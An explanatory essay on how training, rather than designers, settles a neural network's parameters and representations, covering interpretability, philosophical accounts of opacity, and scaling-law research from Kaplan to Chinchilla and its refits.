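# What Designers of Large Neural Networks Understand About the Representations Training Produces

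## What designers specify and what training settles

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. What it computes depends on numbers called parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or even trillions of them. People write the program that does the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets the parameters, gradually adjusting them until the network does well at some task, usually predicting the next piece of a text. During training, the network acquires representations, which are internal patterns of numbers that carry information about the input and that later steps of the computation use.

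Developers know the training procedure and can write it down. Karpathy, in *microgpt* (February 2026), fitted all of it into 200 lines of plain Python, including the documents to learn from, the network itself, the rule for adjusting parameters, and the loops that train the model and then run it. In a comment at the top, quoted in *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), he wrote, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The program produces a small model in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2. It leaves out the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, but developers can write those down too.

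Yet people who run such procedures at the largest scale say they cannot explain the results. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), "We do not understand how our own AI creations work." When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody can say at a precise level why it picks one word over another, or why it occasionally gets something wrong. He called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That may be too strong, since a footnote to the same essay lists economies and snowflakes among the many things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, writing that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

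### Units, layers and loss

The smallest working part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (its bias) and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, which a ReLU would leave unchanged. The weights and biases, called parameters, stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the input.

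Units side by side make up a layer, and each layer feeds the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and interpretability researchers use "neuron" to mean a single hidden unit. Without the ReLU or another nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum, which cannot do some very simple tasks.

Training measures a model's error with a number called the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; if it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent uses these slopes to repeatedly adjust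 every parameter by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers start from random values because they have no idea how to choose good ones, and the model then goes through the prediction task trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (April 2025).

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. At each token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains a wide hidden layer of neurons, works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the stream as it enters the layer:

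h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial list plus everything the blocks have added so far. Barez and colleagues consider this one reason transformers suit close analysis, since a researcher can examine one block's contribution by itself. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The equations contain no term for nouns, cities or lies, so if a model represents such things, it does so through the values of its parameters.

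Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, is next-token prediction on an enormous body of text, and it has been the longest stage for most of the field's history. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, often with the same loss. After that, they train it with rewards. The model produces answers, people or an automatic check score them, and the optimiser shifts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the researcher Sean Trott counts these later stages among the things people do know about, along with the objective and the operations inside the network.

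### Two lists

Designers decide:

- the architecture, meaning how many layers there are, how wide the residual stream is and what kind of blocks fill each layer (DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs);
- the data, from the mix of text in pretraining to the example answers later on;
- the objective, which is the loss in pretraining and whatever earns a reward afterwards;
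- the optimiser, with its update rule, its step size and the random scheme that supplies the starting values;
- the amount of computing, which developers plan with the help of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computing.

Optimisation finds:

- the value of every parameter;
- through those values, the activations that any given input will produce;
- and so the representations, including which properties of the input they carry and what later layers do with them.

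Amodei makes about the same division. He wrote that designers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level algorithm, and that the "actual cognitive mechanisms" emerge from these. The division is a little less clean than the slogan about how and what suggests, because a designer who adds a million pages of Finnish to the data, or who rewards correct proofs, has a great deal of say in what the model learns to do. But the designer does not choose the internal mechanisms the model uses to do it.

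### A network small enough to check by hand

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute XOR. Two hidden ReLU units and an output unit can. Here are two ways to do it.

The difference network computes relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1).

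The counting network computes relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1).

| Input (x1, x2) | Difference network: hidden units | Output | Counting network: hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

Both networks get all four cases right, so no test on those four inputs could tell them apart, but their hidden units have little in common. In the difference network, one hidden unit is active when only x1 is on and the other when only x2 is on. In the counting network, one unit holds the number of inputs that are on, and the other is active only when both are. The hidden layers therefore preserve different information. The difference network's hidden units show which input was on when only one was, but they have the same values for "both" and "neither". The counting network's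 hidden units distinguish "both" from "neither" but have the same values whether x1 or x2 alone was on.

These differences affect the output when someone alters a hidden unit or supplies an input outside the original four. Fixing relu(x2 − x1) at zero makes the difference network output 1 only when x1 alone is on. Fixing relu(x1 + x2 − 1) at zero makes the counting network output the number of inputs that are on, so it gives 2 when both are on. At (0.5, 0.5), the difference network gives 0 and the counting network gives 1. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about large models: two can agree on every test while one relies on features that generalise and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions.

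A designer might ask for two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and the lowest possible error on the four cases. Both networks meet that request. So do infinitely many variants of each, since doubling the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit and halving the weight on its output leaves the network's output unchanged. Each network has nine parameters, counting the zeros, and the designer has specified none of them. A training run might arrive at either solution, or stall before reaching any, and the random starting values can determine which of these happens. Jurafsky and Martin, who print the counting network, note that they chose its weights for the example, whereas real networks learn theirs.

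Suppose training has found eight of the counting network's nine parameters, and the last, which should be −2, is still at −1.5. On the input (1, 1), the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, when it should be 0. The squared-error loss is 0.25, and its slope with respect to this parameter is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. A step of size 0.1 therefore moves the parameter to −1.6, which lowers the output to 0.4 and the loss to 0.16. Further steps bring the parameter closer to −2. The calculation used an error and a slope. Nobody had to decide that the hidden unit should stand for "both on", and the calculation left no record that it does.

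With nine parameters, one can work that out by looking at the numbers. But for a network only slightly larger, even complete access may not be enough to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same exclusive-or task. They tested every sub-network that could be made by deleting units and connections, and found 85 that still solved the task perfectly on their own. For each one, they counted the ways its units could be read as logic gates (AND, OR and the like), given their activations, and found an average of 535.8, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

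When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations the sub-network search found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced that number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. These were toy networks, and the researchers leave open whether language models have the same problem. The sub-network test is also lenient, because a part that can do a job alone may not be the part that does it in the intact network. Still, researchers judge explanations of real models by criteria of this kind, so the result bears on how much meeting those criteria proves.

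### Two senses of "black box"

People call a model a black box for two largely unrelated reasons, the first of which is lack of access. A customer of a paid chatbot sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, but the parameters and activations stay on those computers. Trott observes that he does not know ChatGPT's weights but that OpenAI's employees presumably do, even if the knowledge of how the company trained the model is spread across many of them. Outside researchers cannot run the basic experiments, which require changing the model's activations. A developer can solve this part of the problem by publishing the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, but may still keep the training data private.

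The other reason is lack of understanding, which affects a model's developer as much as anyone who downloads an open model. Researchers with full access can read every parameter and record every activation for any prompt, which is better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain. "But all these numbers don't add up to an explanation," as Quanta Magazine put it. The numbers determine what the model will do, apart from any random choice among likely tokens, so anyone who has them can run the model and see. But they do not provide a way to predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar prompt without running it, or to explain why it responded as it did.

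Researchers know exactly which operations a transformer language model performs, and roughly what attention heads do in general. Trott argues that neither is enough to identify which component of a particular model is responsible for which behaviour. To find that out, researchers have to experiment on the trained model. Trott was replying to a manuscript reviewer who had objected that researchers already know, more or less, how these models work, and that further study of their mechanisms was unnecessary.

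## Degrees of understanding a network

Trott and his reviewer may have agreed on the facts but meant different things by knowing how a model works. "They don't understand it" is ambiguous in the same way. It could refer to any of at least six kinds of knowledge, and a developer can have some of these without the others.

### Six kinds of knowledge

Knowing a network's specification means knowing the choices its designers made, from the architecture to the amount of computation. People can show this knowledge by training a second network of about the same ability, or by writing instructions that let a competent stranger do so. Having a copy of the trained parameters does not show it, because anyone can download them without knowing how they were produced.

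Someone who knows a network's average performance can predict how well it will do over a large set of inputs, for example its loss on new text or the share of exam questions it will get right. The evidence for this knowledge is a forecast recorded before the test or, better still, before training.

Predicting how a model will behave on a given input, without running it on that input, is harder. If a model answers 90% of exam questions correctly, someone who knows only that figure can predict "correct" every time and be right nine times in ten. Identifying which questions the model will get wrong requires knowing more about it than its average score.

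Knowing what a network represents means knowing which properties of the input its activations carry and which of these its later steps use. To show that a network represents a property, researchers have to read the property from the activations on new inputs, then alter the activations and get the change in output that their claim implies. They can do both in the counting network for exclusive-or by reading and altering the hidden unit that is active only when both inputs are on.

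Knowing a network's mechanism means knowing the steps that lead from an input to the output. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, discuss two demanding tests of this. One, from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, is whether a person can repair a broken specimen. The other is whether a person can describe a part's function accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it.

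Finally, one can know why training produced that mechanism rather than another that might have worked as well. Someone who knows this can predict which changes to the data, the starting values or the length of training would have led to a different mechanism, and can test the prediction by retraining the network. In *grokking*, for example, a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to do well on examples it has never seen. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network's internal complexity typically falls during the change, as though a compact rule had replaced the memorised examples. A researcher could describe the network perfectly before and after the change and still not know why it happened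 when it did.

The six degrees of understanding do not come in a fixed order. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, counters of two types sit on a grid, and any counter with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other type moves to the nearest free square. This mechanism takes a minute to learn, but nobody can tell from a large starting grid where a particular counter will end up. Conversely, someone who has used one chatbot every day for a year may predict its refusals fairly well while knowing nothing about how it works internally.

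### Accounts of opacity and understanding

Philosophers usually discuss these matters as questions of opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. He was writing about scientific simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to language models, on the ground that neither users nor engineers can follow in real time the steps that lead to an output.

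Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a person can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing a large computation down would not help much. A model that uses 100 billion parameters does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token, and a person doing one every second without sleeping would need about 3,200 years for a single token. Even someone who finished might not know how the steps combine to give the result, or how much each contributed.

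Humphreys's definition also makes opacity all or nothing, since not knowing one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. Which elements are relevant also varies, since, as Humphreys says, one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. A forecaster who cares only about a model's loss can ignore nearly everything inside it, while an engineer who wants to repair one wrong answer cannot. Calling a model opaque is therefore not very informative unless we know what someone wants to find out about it.

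Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, classifies opacity by its source. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, the people looking at it may lack technical skill, or the opacity may come from the characteristics of machine learning and the scale at which people use it. Publishing the algorithm would remedy the secrecy, and education would remedy the lack of skill, but neither would help a model's own engineers much. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity itself, and that her last source is a variant of what Humphreys had described. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that both Burrell and Humphreys trace opacity to the limitations of the people involved, when some opacity in machine learning has other sources. Burrell's list helps in choosing a remedy, but it does not identify which knowledge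 is missing.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing what algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of them without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and reading the code would not reveal that. Someone can follow the numbers through the layers of a trained network, at least if it is small, without knowing how the learned algorithm arrives at a classification. Creel concludes that such networks lack functional transparency.

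Creel, however, applies "functional transparency" both to the learning algorithm, which developers know completely, and to the algorithm that training produces, which they know much less well. She recommends subdividing the term where that helps. Her standard for the learned algorithm is also rather generous. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around a single case and lists the few factors that mattered most, such as sneezing and headache for a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a gain in functional transparency, even though she says the classifier itself never builds such a linear model. A doctor could therefore gain functional transparency and still be mistaken about the mechanism. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) object more broadly to ideals of transparency, arguing that people can see a system without knowing how it works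 or being able to govern it.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) considers how scientists use models to understand other things, such as diseases. She argues that the main obstacle to this is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than ignorance of the model's insides. Schelling's model, for example, showed how segregation could arise from fairly mild preferences, and nobody needed to know what programming language it ran in to learn this from it. But the model could not explain segregation in any real city until researchers found some evidence, years later, that such preferences affect where people move.

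She then compares three equally opaque neural networks. The first detects melanoma in photographs, and because doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, it can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, learned to predict 78 conditions from the medical records of more than 700,000 people, but it seems in part to track doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. The third guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five images of each person, it told a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time. Its makers offered this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network was also picking up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Sullivan argues that it gives no understanding of what causes sexual orientation.

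Her examples suggest an objection, which is that evidence about the link can depend on evidence about the mechanism. To find out whether a network relies on the mole or on some accident of the photograph, someone has to look inside it, at least roughly. Sullivan herself recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most, for catching a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Also, a developer who asks why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer wants to understand the chatbot itself, and Sullivan grants that black boxes can prevent that.

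Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, propose that, for now, people best understand a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines, and engineers can change them to solve new problems. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they understand how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

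Their argument is about compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, despite all the instruction books. Much of what people know about the world doesn't follow from anything simpler, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. A network that matches people has to store a great deal of such knowledge. Researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, which is still far more than a person can make sense of.

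But knowing the recipe is not enough to know which network training produced. The same specification can lead to either of the exclusive-or networks, and in grokking a network goes from memorising to generalising within a single run, while the objective and learning rule stay the same. A network can also store many arbitrary facts without its mechanism being equally complicated. A dictionary is full of such facts, but one sentence can explain how to look up a word. Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. To pass their severe test, the language would have to let people write a powerful network directly, without training one.

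### A chip, a worm and an anaesthetic

Complete data about a system are not enough to reveal its mechanism. Jonas and Kording treated a simulated MOS 6502 processor as though it were a brain, with three video games as its behaviour, to see how much of its known mechanism the standard methods of neuroscience would recover. This processor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a near-identical version ran Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so the voltage on every wire could be simulated. Engineers also know how the chip works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to change the contents of its registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

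Jonas and Kording first removed transistors from the chip one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. A transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong does a small part of something like addition, so it would be a mistake to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Other transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, though they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of whether activity in one region helped predict activity in another found some real influences but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six components, some matched its clock and its read-write signal, but finding these gave little insight into how the chip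 processes information.

So Jonas and Kording could reproduce everything the chip did, but their analysis found only traces of what it represents and almost nothing about its mechanism. This counts against the methods, since electrical engineering students routinely learn the mechanism. The test was also narrow, because the chip only started three games. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can set up experiments like that on a trained network, but they have no engineer's diagram to check their conclusions against.

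The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses. Scientists published a map of them in 1986, having drawn the connections by hand, according to Scientific American. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. It was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. Scientists disagree about how much the map has achieved. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, one says that the map alone "has not explained anything", although the article adds that researchers have learned a lot by combining it with other tools.

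The chip is a better example than the worm of how a full wiring diagram can fail to bring understanding. People sometimes cite the worm as proof of this, but the data on it are far from complete. Modellers do not know which connections excite and which inhibit, so *Explanatory power of C elegans neural models* rates explanations drawn from such models as weak and highly uncertain. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* points out that the existing datasets are too small to build a model of the whole worm and come from different animals. Artificial networks have none of these gaps. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observed that researchers know every connection in such a network, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, yet still have to ask what it would mean to understand one.

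With anaesthetics, by contrast, people get good results without knowing the mechanism. Trott lists anaesthesia, along with dark matter and consciousness, among the things people understand less well than toaster ovens. Chemists know what molecule they are making, and anaesthetists know what dose will keep most patients still during surgery. Researchers have identified some of the receptors involved but have not settled how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Patients vary, so the anaesthetist monitors each one and adjusts the dose. Even so, a few people have an inherited reaction to certain anaesthetics that can kill them, and average results don't identify them. A developer who has tested a model on many prompts is in a similar position, but also has to deal with new prompts from the public.

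For a language model, the six kinds of knowledge come to this:

| Knowledge of | What would count as having it |
|---|---|
| The specification | Training another model of about the same ability from a written description of the architecture, data, objective, optimiser and computing |
| Average performance | Forecasting the loss or test scores, within a stated margin, before training or testing |
| Behaviour on a given input | Predicting responses to unfamiliar prompts, without running the model, better than average performance alone would allow |
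| What is represented | Reading a property from the activations on new text, and changing the output as expected by altering them |
| The mechanism | Tracing a response to the steps that produced it, and predicting what happens when someone removes, repairs or replaces one |
| Why training produced the mechanism | Predicting which change to the data or the training would produce a different one, and confirming it by retraining |

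## What scaling experiments predict

Of these six kinds of knowledge, developers have the most about average performance, which they gained by experiment. They fit scaling laws to the losses of a series of trained networks, then extrapolate to a network nobody has trained yet. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which every doubling of the model's size, for example, multiplies the loss by the same factor.

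### From AlexNet to GPT-3

In 2012, before there were scaling laws for large networks, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network now called AlexNet in an annual contest to label photographs from ImageNet. Its five best guesses missed the right label on 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Similar networks dated from the 1980s, but AlexNet was larger, with about 60 million parameters, and it learned from 1.2 million photographs over five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The three researchers expected faster cards and bigger collections of photographs to improve the results further, but they could not tell from one network by how much.

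In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error changes with the amount of training data. They took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as big as the last, and searched for the network that did best with each portion. The work took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics processors. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data.

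Theorists had expected error to fall as a power of the amount of training data, but their derivations mostly gave exponents of −0.5 or −1, while Hestness and colleagues usually measured between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation the exponent was −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%, when an exponent of −0.5 would have cut it by 29%. Better architectures lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. The team recommended more data and computing as the safer investment, because new architectures often depend on what it called "unreliable epiphany".

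Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers, mostly at OpenAI. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into initial lists of numbers (the embeddings). The training text, between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of it, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When neither data nor computing was in short supply, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

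L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, N, cuts the loss by about 5% (a factor of 2^−0.076). Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss fell in a similar way with the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and the amount of computation (0.050). The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

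OpenAI then trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the largest model in that study. Its loss was close to the extrapolated trend. But people remember GPT-3 mainly for an ability the trend did not cover, which was picking up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt contained a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, the model would often continue with the right translation, although its parameters had not changed. OpenAI's researchers tested this on dozens of tasks, with no examples, one, or several. More examples generally helped, and larger models gained more from them. The researchers had seen signs of this ability in earlier models and hoped for it, but they had not designed a mechanism for it. They trained the model to predict the next token, and learned how well it could pick up tasks from its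 prompt by measuring this afterwards.

### Chinchilla and the division of computing

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computing to make the model larger. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computing should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. They also advised stopping while the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Developers followed this approach, training GPT-3, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each.

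For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models at DeepMind. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computing means about 3.2 times as much of each. They then trained Chinchilla with the same computing as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, and it averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

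One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final loss of every run, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant, 1.69, estimates the loss of a perfect predictor, since even a perfect predictor cannot know for certain what someone will write next. The middle term is the cost of having only N parameters, and the last is the cost of having trained on only D tokens. For the two DeepMind models the terms come to:

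| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Constant | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Cost of limited data | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's greater size lowered its loss by 0.03, but its shorter training raised it by 0.09. The net difference of 0.06 means that Chinchilla typically gave the correct next token a probability about 6% higher, in relative terms, than Gopher did.

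The formula also shows that Gopher's computation was badly divided between parameters and tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so adding 1% more parameters takes as much extra computation as adding 1% more tokens. For Gopher, 1% more parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.00018, while 1% more tokens would have lowered it by about 0.0007, about four times as much.

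Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the error in the 2020 recipe to the step size, which developers usually reduce gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and took the results of shorter training from partway through, when the steps were still large. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Short training therefore looked worse than it was, which matters most when the budget is small. This made the best model size for small budgets look smaller than it was, so the best size appeared to rise too steeply as budgets grew. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller than those in the later study, and the trend bends slightly with size.

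Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced most of the disagreement just by counting or not counting the embeddings. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model, so leaving them out makes small models look smaller and exaggerates how fast the best model size grows. These explanations are compatible, and each concerns how people ran or analysed the experiments.

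Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. If models grow quickly and data slowly, the law for computing eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that this conflict would occur at about a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop-days of computing, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Training Gopher took roughly two thirds of that amount of computing.

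The 2022 formula had its own errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to check it but did not have the data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The printed constants did not fit these runs. One reason was rounding, because changing the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 shifts the last term by about 13% for a typical run. The other was that the program fitting the formula had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The same fault had produced margins of error so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify them. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit, which leaves out five outliers, is:

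L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

This gives 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, so Chinchilla is still better, but by half as much. The new constants also remove a contradiction. The printed constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had 20, the ratio that DeepMind's other two methods supported. The new constants also give about 20. With them, 1% more parameters would have helped Chinchilla almost as much as 1% more tokens, as should happen when compute is divided optimally between the two.

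The printed and refitted constants both fit the range the runs covered, but they can give very different predictions outside it. If a developer had only 300 billion tokens and wanted to match Chinchilla by making the model bigger, no size would be enough according to the printed constants, while the refitted ones give about 2.2 trillion parameters.

The best ratio also depends on how much the model will be used. Training on twenty tokens per parameter takes the least compute to reach a given loss, but a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it. A company that expects many users may therefore train a small model on far more than twenty tokens per parameter.

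Used with care, these curves can predict the average performance of models trained with far more computing than the models used to fit them. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where C is computing and c is the loss that remains however much computing is used. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and tested it on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very accurate. OpenAI wanted it because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings.

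### Architecture by trial

Scaling laws help a developer decide how large a model to train, but not what to put in its layers. Designers have mostly settled that by trying alternatives.

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020), then at Google, tested gated versions of the MLP block. The ordinary block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a ReLU or a similar function, and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated block multiplies its input by two different matrices, applies the function to only one of the results, multiplies the two results together number by number, and then multiplies by a third matrix. Shazeer tried five gated versions with different functions, including one with no function. To keep the parameter count and computation the same despite the extra matrix, he reduced the hidden layer from 3,072 units to 2,048.

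He trained each model to fill in missing stretches of text. The ReLU model reached a loss of 1.677. All five gated versions did better, and the best two, GEGLU and SwiGLU, reached 1.633 and 1.636. Repeated shorter runs of the same design typically differed by 0.003 to 0.010, so the improvement was real, but the order of the top two may be due to chance. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, which applies only roughly to these models, switching from ReLU to either of the top two lowered the loss about as much as adding 40% more parameters would.

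Shazeer gave no reason for the improvement, joking that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) later confirmed the result by comparing many published changes to the transformer in a single setup. GEGLU again had a lower loss than the other activation functions of the same size, at 1.807 against 1.865 for the standard model. Two of the functions made the model clearly worse. Meta's Llama models use SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) looks for an explanation in how gating affects optimisation, but still describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood.

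So designers can have good reasons for choosing a component without knowing what it enables the network to do. For example, they choose SwiGLU because models with it have a lower loss.

### What a falling loss leaves out

Average loss over all kinds of text can hide large differences between them. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher on The Pile, a public collection of text. They measured loss in bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Chinchilla's loss was 16% lower than Gopher's on old books from Project Gutenberg but less than 3% lower on mathematics problems. Jurassic-1, which had trained on far less text, had a lower loss than Chinchilla on the mathematics problems.

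The gap between loss and what people want a model to do is wider. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this at the time, comparing loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which inventions lie behind it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

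Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers score the models. For example, a model might get credit for a sum with a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, and errors in different digits are independent, it will get the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit, it will be right 17% of the time, and at 90%, 59%. Accuracy per digit may therefore have risen steadily while the score stayed near zero and then shot up. With a measure that gives partial credit, the jump disappears.

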